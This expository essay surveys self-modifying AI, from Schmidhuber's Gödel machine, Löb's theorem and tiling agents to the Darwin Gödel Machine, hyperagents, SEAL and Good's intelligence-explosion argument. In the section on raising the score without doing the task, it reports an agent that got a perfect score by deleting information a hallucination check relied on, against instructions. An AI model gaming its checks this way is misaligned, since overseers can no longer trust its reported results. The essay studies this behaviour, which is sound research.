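Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if they already determine everything it does. He answered that learning changes only the "less pretentious" rules, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Presumably he meant that Congress can pass and repeal laws while the Constitution stays the same. But the Constitution includes a procedure for amending it, and Americans could use that procedure to amend the procedure itself, which seems to leave nothing fixed.

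Douglas Hofstadter took up this problem in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He imagined a form of chess in which a move can change the rules, and even the rules for changing the rules. He argued that however many levels the players can change, an "inviolate" level remains, such as their shared conventions for interpreting the rules. In a computer, the inviolate level is the hardware, because a program can overwrite all its instructions without changing how the processor carries out instructions.

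This solves the puzzle, because the fixed rules that describe everything the machine will do are those of its hardware. The program is part of the machine's stored contents, which change according to those rules.

### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an initial program, p, with two parts that share the computer's time. A problem solver interacts with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. A proof searcher looks for a replacement program that is provably better than continuing to run p.

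To prove anything about itself, the machine needs axioms, statements that it may use without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, for example that the number marking the current instruction normally goes up by one at each step
- the rewards and costs, for example that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11"
- what the designers know about the environment, including probabilities
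- the initial contents of the machine's memory, including p itself
- the utility function, a formula for what the machine is supposed to maximize.

Including p in its own axioms doesn't cause a regress, for the same reason that a quine doesn't. Schmidhuber's main example of a utility function is expected future reward:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the environment's state, r is the reward at each time step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given s and Env.

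The searcher tries out programs that write proofs, rather than every possible proof. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. In phase i of the search, the machine runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. In phase 10, for example, a technique with a probability of 1/16 gets 64 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1024 gets a single step. A technique can't add a false step to a proof, because it can extend the proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what some part of the memory contains at a given time.

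The search stops when it reaches a target theorem, which concerns a particular replacement program and a particular time t₁:

u(switch at t₁) > u(don't switch at t₁)

A short routine then checks that enough time remains before t₁. If so, it sets a memory bit called the switchbit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to the replacement. The replacement can overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function. The machine can't simply adopt a utility function that makes rewards easy to get, because it must first prove that the change is good by its present utility function.

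### The claim of global optimality

A program that accepts any improvement it finds might miss a larger one. Schmidhuber proves that the Gödel machine avoids this mistake, because it switches only if it can prove that switching now is worth more than continuing to search, including whatever the search would later find. Suppose switching to program A today is worth 100, but continuing to search would find program B tomorrow and be worth 120 in all. The target theorem for A is then false, since 100 is less than 120, and the machine shouldn't be able to prove it.

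Schmidhuber proves in his global optimality theorem that any switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for its searcher to produce an alternative. He assumes that designers can write the utility function as a formula, and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. Consistency doesn't seem to be enough, though, because axioms that describe the wrong hardware may be consistent and still let the machine prove that a harmful change is good. The axioms must also be true, at least in what they imply about utility. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine would prove statements about probabilities.

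"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The theorem compares the switch only with what this searcher would otherwise go on to do, given its axioms and remaining time. The theorem still holds if the machine never finds a proof and so never replaces its initial problem solver.

### Why nobody has built a practical one

Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial solver begins with a long set-up phase, although pressing a lever repeatedly would earn the maximum reward. The machine can easily prove that it should stop the set-up and start pressing. It might also prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

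Most useful improvements would be much harder to prove. Schmidhuber shows that if a technique w, with probability P(w), could find a proof in f steps, the search takes at most a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps. He calls this an optimal order of complexity because P(w) doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But a technique made of 100 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the search could take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ steps for each step the technique takes. The machine may shorten the search by rewriting its searcher, but it must first use its current searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

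The axioms are a problem as well. For a task such as finding the shortest route through a network, designers can state the goal exactly and give a reward of 1 divided by the route's length. Nobody knows how to write equally exact axioms about how people will respond to a chatbot's advice. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can use the standard axioms of probability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such a machine must still assume initial probabilities for different environments. Since these are arbitrary, its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right. A proof can remove mistakes in reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion, but it can't make the assumptions any more likely to be true. (The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proofs altogether and tests its changes.)

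A Gödel machine would also miss some real improvements even if it had unlimited time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a program's score as 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q scores 1 and p scores 0. Running q will confirm that it scores 1. But p may score 0 because it runs forever, and the halting problem means that no method can confirm this in every case.

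By working through all possible proofs, a program could list every improvement that a fixed set of axioms can prove. No program can list all the true improvements without also listing false ones, so the provable list must leave some true improvements out. It must leave out infinitely many, because if only a finite number were missing, a programmer could complete the list by hand. Moser and colleagues conclude that any rule that accepts only provable improvements, including the Gödel machine's, is too conservative in this sense.

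Moser and colleagues also show that, even without a requirement for proofs, no automatic gate can always give an answer, accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses a diagonal program similar to Strachey's. The program outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Requiring proofs means missing some improvements in order to avoid accepting false ones, which is reasonable for a change that the program might not be able to undo.

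### Löb's theorem

A machine that rewrites its own proof searcher raises a different problem. Its successor will keep acting on proofs, and the question is whether the machine can prove that those proofs will be trustworthy.

Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ". It would be natural to expect T to be able to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, since this says only that if T proves φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't:

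If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can vouch for its proofs of a statement only if it already proves that statement. The derivation uses three facts about proof, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If T proves a statement, T also proves that it does so.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). In words, if an implication and its first part are both provable, so is its second part.
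- T proves □φ → □□φ. In words, if φ is provable, it is provable that φ is provable.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians construct much as programmers construct a quine. Let ψ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), because of how ψ is defined. By the Löb conditions, it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
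3. T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Combining this with step 2, it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. From steps 1 and 3, T proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. Since T proves ψ, it proves □ψ. From step 4, it therefore proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

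### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent A takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Handing over is itself an action, so A first has to prove that whatever B does will be safe. It could try to argue like this:

1. If B takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
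2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So whatever B does is safe.

A can establish the first step by reading B's code. The second step has the form □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. If T proved it for every action, it would also have to prove that disastrous actions are safe. So A can't complete the argument, even if B is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI.

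If its successor B had only ten possible actions, A might still be able to approve B by proving each action safe in advance. But much of the reason to build a more capable successor is that it will find good actions that A couldn't have worked out. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that A has to affirm every judgement of this kind that B might make, not just one particular judgement.

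A would have the same difficulty with an exact copy of itself, so the problem is with A's general trust in T, not with B's code or with B being faster or cleverer. The same paper points out that an agent can't affirm the soundness of its reasoning even before it modifies itself.

### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. But each successor can prove less than the agent before it, and after three handovers the agent has only T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

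Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that would approve successors much like themselves without this decline. They called these tiling agents, because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. *Tiling Agents*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that the first agent has to trust a whole chain of later agents to keep goals similar to its own. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two ways to construct endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's ability to prove things falls below a chosen level.

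One of these constructions, due to Benja Fallenstein, uses an unspecified whole number κ. An agent trusts what its successor proves about κ only after replacing κ with κ − 1. Because κ has no definite value, every agent can use the same system, and the decline doesn't weaken the axioms. However, an agent can prove only that its goal will hold for a limited number of steps, which depends on κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that their methods only partly solved the underlying puzzles.

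In a 2015 paper, Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the wider problem of how an agent can reason about a cleverer successor without being able to predict exactly what it will do. They called this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They also discussed what can go wrong when an agent trusts its successor too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Today it proves that its successor will make sure someone presses the button, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor and every agent after it reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A solution therefore has to allow enough trust for the handover, but not so much that an agent can falsely prove that someone will press the button. Their proposals limited what agents could conclude about later agents, and applied to simplified models in which agents rely on proofs.

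Designers could instead keep the system of proof fixed. *Paradoxes of rational agency* notes that one response could amount to restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. People would vouch for the proof checker, and the machine could change anything else without having to prove the checker sound. This would put Hofstadter's inviolate level partly in the software. It looks like the most practical response for a proof-based machine, but the machine could not improve every part of itself, since it could never adopt a better logic.

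*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the logic itself. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are built on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this inconsistency. Any replacement has to weaken the Löb conditions, the use of self-referring sentences, or the principle that what the agent knows or proves is true.

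### Trust without certainty

Other researchers don't require an agent to have a proof before it acts. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that choose actions by expected utility.

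Such agents need a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have neither proved nor disproved. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that does this. It treats its probabilities as market prices and revises them as it computes, so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

A logical inductor has a form of trust in its own later beliefs. If it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. This trust avoids Löb's theorem because it is approximate and isn't a proof that the later beliefs will be true.

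The guarantee holds only in the long run, and gives no bound on how long the inductor has to run before its trust is justified. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Small doubts about the safety of each change also add up when an agent modifies itself many times. If each of 1,000 changes independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be only about 37%. This is the best reason to keep looking for proofs, at least for the parts of a program that control which later changes are accepted.

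### How far the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber discusses the limits that Gödel and Rice discovered, but not Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem affects which proofs of target theorems exist. It doesn't refute his optimality theorem, which applies only if the machine finds such a proof.

A machine doesn't have to rely on its successor's proofs when the successor is simple enough to analyse completely. If the machine switches to pressing a lever, for example, its successor won't be proving anything. If pressing the lever already earns the maximum reward, the machine also doesn't have to predict what its searcher would have found. It is harder to say what happens when a rewrite speeds up the problem solver and leaves the searcher unchanged. The old and new versions would then rely on the same axioms, so doubts about those axioms might cancel out when the two are compared, but the machine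 would still have to prove that they do.

The obstacle matters most when the replacement has a new proof searcher whose later rewrites the machine can't work out in advance. The natural argument for such a replacement is that it will change itself only when it has a proof, and that what it proves will be true. Löb's theorem prevents the machine from establishing the second claim in general. Schmidhuber says that a proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the change is good for all the later changes it affects. That is correct if the axioms are true, but it also means that the proof must establish a great deal. The machine would need another way to prove it, and for many worthwhile rewrites there may not be one.

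Not everyone thinks the obstacle is an important limit on self-improving machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes that AI's recent successes came after researchers turned from logic to statistical learning. Today's language models don't choose their actions by proving them safe. Moser and colleagues mention the obstacle as related work, but attribute the Gödel machine's conservatism to the gap between true and provable improvements, which would remain even if someone completely overcame the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

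Schmidhuber is untroubled by improvements that the machine can't prove are useful. He argues that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, people couldn't do much about it either. This would follow only if people also needed proofs before they changed a program. A programmer who thinks of a faster way to sort a list usually tests it on some lists and keeps it if it sorts them correctly and in less time.

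## Rewriting one's own code by trial and test

Several research groups have built programs that rewrite their own code by trial and test, as programmers do. Such a program writes a changed version of itself, runs it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and uses the score to decide which versions to build on next. This method needs no axioms, but a good score on a few dozen tasks is much weaker assurance than a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-documented example in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They gave up on proof because even a change that looks obviously useful, such as a new testing tool, may confuse the model that has to use it.

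Zhang and colleagues' program is a coding agent, a language model in a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The agent edits only the scaffold. They say it could in principle rewrite the scripts that train a model, but they left this for later because of the computing it would require.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A run starts from one simple agent with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other displays whole files and overwrites them. The system then goes through 80 rounds and produces one new agent in each:

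1. It picks a parent at random from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request that a programmer might post on the code-sharing site GitHub.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on its own code. The result is a new agent.
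4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140 on one of the two benchmarks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The weight that a parent gets in the random choice is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the system is about as likely to pick either.

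The archive keeps the search from getting stuck in dead ends. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

When an agent edits its code, the result is a new agent, and the parent stays unchanged in the archive, much as von Neumann's machine could have offspring with a different unit D. Strictly speaking, then, the whole system modifies its own code over time, rather than any single agent, and the system can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents.

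### The gains and what produced them

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each repair. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran three altered versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
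| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit weakened every agent that came after it. With the archive but without self-editing, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. So most of the gain came from searching through many edits and testing them, and a smaller part from using improved agents as editors. The table has only one figure for each version, but Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This suggests that a ten-point gap on Polyglot is more than luck.

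The Polyglot column covers only 50 tasks, which also guided the search. On the whole benchmark, the best agent rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on those 50 tasks. A gain normally shrinks somewhat when the top scorer among many candidates is tested on new tasks. The SWE-bench result is probably somewhat inflated too, since the tasks behind it also guided the search.

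The edits themselves are ones that a competent programmer might make:

- The file tool learned to show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
- It also learned to replace one passage of text, and to refuse if that passage appears more than once.
- The agent checks whether its repair is empty or alters only test files. If so, it starts again, up to three attempts in all.
- The agent produces several repairs and has a model choose the best.

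These changes often helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark it had not encountered before. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained only 1.3 points on that benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count this result as evidence that the improvements generalize, but it looks more like evidence that they mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

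One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000. Testing probably accounts for most of the cost, since testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350 (60 Polyglot tasks cost $5). Every version ran for the same number of rounds, but the versions without self-editing or without the archive cost only about $10,000 each. The full system roughly matched OpenHands, the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

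### A flawed benchmark

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it to remove unsolvable tasks, but the filtering proved inadequate. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, describes an audit that OpenAI released that February. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

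The bad tests lower the scores of early and late agents alike, so they don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%. They do more harm during the search, because when a test rejects a correct repair, the edit that led to it adds nothing to the agent's score, and o1 may then propose a fix for a fault that the agent doesn't have.

The effect of training on the problems is harder to assess. The first and last agents ran on the same model, so if it had memorized any solutions, both could use them. But better tools and repeated attempts might help the later agent turn a partly memorized repair into a working one. The gain would still be real, but part of it would come from retrieving answers better.

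The sample was also narrow, since all 200 tasks came from three Python projects, and about three-quarters came from one, the web framework Django. The Polyglot results are therefore better evidence of general improvement, although they are less impressive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) keeps 50 of the old tasks, 25 from Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. Its main comparison, however, uses 60 tasks from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, drawn from 11 projects.

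### Other agents that edit their scaffolds

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, report a similar rise, from 17% to 53%, on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Their agent also edits its own code without changing the model's weights. The tasks differ, so the 53% doesn't show that it is better than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The version in the table that always builds on the best-scoring agent imitates this design, and it did worse than the full Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a negative result for the Self-Improving Coding Agent as "Agent Framework Saturation", a name that suggests improving the scaffold eventually stops helping.

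The Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers include Schmidhuber, instead picks parents by how well their descendants perform, because an agent's own score may be a poor guide to this. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks and its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 30% and its descendants average 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if the two had the same number of children, but B is the better ancestor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the measure of descendants' performance clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor with all its descendants.

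In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the machine keeps a probability distribution for each clade's success rate, draws one value from each, and uses the draws to decide which agent to extend. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so the machine sometimes selects it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of the measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the machine can only estimate that value from the descendants produced so far.

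The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the step in which o1 reads the logs and proposes an improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The design also allows for work other than coding. An agent that gets better at repairing software probably gets better at repairing itself, but this may not hold for an agent that gets better at reviewing papers.

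Over five runs on the whole of Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to a median of 26.7%, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They did much better than the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine at predicting whether conferences would accept papers and at writing reward formulas to train a simulated four-legged robot. When people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step for these two tasks, the hyperagents' remaining lead was not statistically significant, so their advantage is mainly that they don't need people to do this rewriting.

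In a further experiment, the agents could also edit the rule for choosing parents, which began as a purely random choice. They reinvented several standard search methods. Their average score on the two jobs was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule, but none of these differences was significant.

Some newer agents change their scaffolds during a task. Live-SWE-agent, for example, makes new tools for itself as it works. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, reports that its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. This gain is far smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points, but the starting score was also far higher, presumably because the model was stronger. A better scaffold has less to add when the model already solves most of the tasks with a plain one.

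### SEAL, which alters the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system that changes the model's weights, which all these agents leave alone. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples based on the passage and sometimes training settings. A fixed procedure then trains the model on those examples. SEAL tests the changed model and rewards self-edits that improved its results, so the model learns to write more useful ones. On questions from the SQuAD reading benchmark, answered without seeing the passage, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own examples also worked better than ones written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

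SEAL changes its source code more deeply than an agent that edits its scaffold, but it has less control over the change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, whereas SEAL's self-edits can only supply data and settings to a training procedure that people chose.

| System | What it can read | What it can change | What stays fixed |
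|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold and o1's proposal | Its scaffold | Model, benchmark, diagnosis step, archive, choice of parent |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its scaffold | Its scaffold | Model, benchmark |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Its scaffold | Model, benchmark, rule for choosing which agent to extend |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, earlier agents and their results | Its scaffold, including the part that plans edits | Model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds, usually the choice of parent |
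| SEAL | The passage it has to learn | Its weights, through data and settings that it writes | Running code, training procedure, benchmark |

None of the five can change its benchmark, because a system able to rewrite its own test could raise its score without improving at anything.

### Raising the score without doing the task

A fixed benchmark doesn't fully prevent this. Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out results of tests it had never run. They scored agents with an automatic check for these made-up results. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two edits without fixing the fault. It removed information that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave that information in place. Such cases were more common when agents could see the check's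 code, so the researchers hid it.

They read logs and edits from the main experiments and found no sign that agents had stored answers to particular tests. This matters because o1 receives the hidden tests when it proposes improvements. The gains on a benchmark new to the agent also count against stored answers. Zhang and colleagues withheld the final test tasks from their hyperagents, but they acknowledge that an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the scores that guide its search.

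The Gödel machine would have the same problem, because if its utility function rewards the wrong thing, its proofs will only show that a rewrite scores better on that function.

### What the agents know about themselves

These systems need little self-knowledge. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has access to its scaffold, but a different model studies the code and decides what is wrong with it. The agent then receives an ordinary programming request, which it could carry out equally well without recognizing the code as its own, just as Perry watched a man with a leaking sack in a mirror without realizing that he was that man.

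The agents also understand poorly what their edits will do. Only 51.3% of the agents produced in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, so nearly half of the edits disabled the ability needed for the next edit. The system still works because it tests each new agent and keeps the parent. Trial and test largely replaces the understanding Turing had in mind when he spoke of a machine predicting the effects of alterations to its own structure.

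SEAL goes further and changes its weights without reading any of them, about as blindly as Newman's chess routine edited itself.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that an agent needs to assess its own abilities, plan what to learn and judge how well it learned. They found that existing agents mostly left these jobs to fixed routines designed by people.

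Hyperagents do more of this for themselves. Without being told to, they wrote code that recorded the scores of earlier versions and stored notes about them. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and a later version had "over-corrected". In another case, an agent found that it was accepting 99% of papers, which made it right only 49% of the time. After a correction, that rose to 63%.

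This is useful self-knowledge, and the agents act on it. But it comes from score sheets and logs rather than introspection. It describes the scaffold's behaviour and gives the model that writes the notes no new information about its own weights.

### Better editors or better test-takers

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on a coding benchmark is also better at editing itself, because self-editing is a coding task. A higher score doesn't by itself show this, but two of the system's results support the assumption. When improved agents did the editing, the best agent scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench than when the starting agent made every edit. More of the new agents could also still edit code, 51.3% compared with 32.5%.

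Zhang and colleagues tested editing ability more directly. They took an agent's editing part, froze it, and let it produce up to 50 new task agents for an unfamiliar job. Their measure is

imp@50 = (score of the best new agent) − (score of the agent it started from)

The job was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and the starting agents scored zero or close to it.

| Editor | Median imp@50 |
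|---|---|
| The original, untrained editor | 0 |
| From the Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to paper review and robotics | 0 |
| From hyperagents that had worked on paper review and robotics | 0.63 |

When the researchers transferred only the hyperagents' editing part, the gain was still 0.62. When they transferred only the part that does the tasks, it was 0.10. So the hyperagents had learned something about editing that was useful in a new field, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents apparently had not. (The older system's fixed diagnosis step may share the blame, since the agents had to follow its proposals.)

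The score of 0.63 overstates how much the hyperagents improved at grading, because part of the gain came from fixing the output format. The original task agent scored zero because it didn't give its grades in the required format, not because the model couldn't grade. In another trial, the researchers started with a working grader designed by people and gave it a transferred editor. After 200 rounds, its accuracy on the full set of problems had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%.

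The head start from editing experience also fades. After 200 rounds in which they could keep editing themselves, transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61. That difference could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the experience led to better final results.

The robot experiment is more encouraging, because its starting agent sometimes produced a working formula and scored 0.06. The best agents reached a median of 0.213 with an editor that never changed and 0.372 with editors that could improve themselves, a statistically significant difference.

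These agents get better at editing themselves as well as at the benchmark. But the improvement is modest and confined to the scaffold, and in the hyperagent experiments progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, and suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may have caused the plateau. The fixed model may be just as important, since every edit a hyperagent makes to its editor is still limited by what the same model can generate.

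## When self-modification becomes recursive self-improvement

Self-modification becomes recursive self-improvement when each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. For example, a program that looks for ways to make software run faster could also work on its own code. If it changes the colour of its menus, it has modified itself but isn't better at anything. If it makes the menus load faster, it has improved itself, but the next improvement will be just as hard to find. Speeding up its own search is a step in recursive self-improvement, because the program can then try more changes per hour and will probably find the next good one sooner.

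A program that improves itself can stop improving almost as soon as it starts. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and programmers often use a compiler to translate its own source code. If they add a trick for producing faster code, the compiler can apply the trick to itself and run faster. Compiling it a second time gains nothing, because the compiler still contains only the one new trick.

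Researchers disagree about how much feedback "recursive self-improvement" requires. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help produce better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no people at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term in the last sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. If the term requires only that each gain helps with the next, a process can be recursive while people still do much of the work, and it need not speed up.

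### From the atomic pile to the intelligence explosion

Turing came close to the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1950, while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, a single idea can lead to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical", but he had no argument that it could, and he admitted that he meant the passage to encourage belief rather than to prove anything.

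Turing's comparison concerns ideas that lead to more ideas, not machines that design better machines. A supercritical mind might have endless ideas without getting better at having them. But Turing identified the quantity that matters, which is how much each step contributes to the next.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951) that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior if it "could do its own programming". Taken literally, this has not held up well. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, but the company finds that people are still much better at deciding what to work on. Good could reply that programming includes deciding what to write.

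I. J. Good gave the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

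Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two researchers who described the Löbian obstacle, extended Good's argument. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), he popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001 and 2008 and may have invented it. He used the term "seed AI" for a program designed to start the process. Good's machine surpasses people from the start, whereas a seed AI could begin well below human ability, provided it can improve its own code well enough for the gains to build on each other.

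### The premises Good left out

The first step of Good's argument is fairly strong. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than any person at designing machines, it should be able to design one better than people could, and so better than itself. This assumes only that a better machine is possible. Getting from one better machine to an explosion takes three more premises:

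1. Skill at design transfers. Each new machine must be better at designing machines, and not only at chemistry or chess.
2. Returns don't fall too fast. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, greater skill may not make up for it.
3. Nothing else holds the process back. Designers need experiments, computing power and data as well as intelligence.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine almost guarantees the first premise, because such a machine surpasses people at everything. For real systems, the premise has to be tested. For example, Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents transferred their editing skill to an unfamiliar task, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents apparently did not.

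Cunningham and colleagues add that the skills needed for the loop may be narrow. A model might keep getting better at making training more efficient without improving much at, say, running a business. The loop could then speed up with little effect on the rest of the economy. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every ability at once, because a computer can quickly check whether a training program has become faster.

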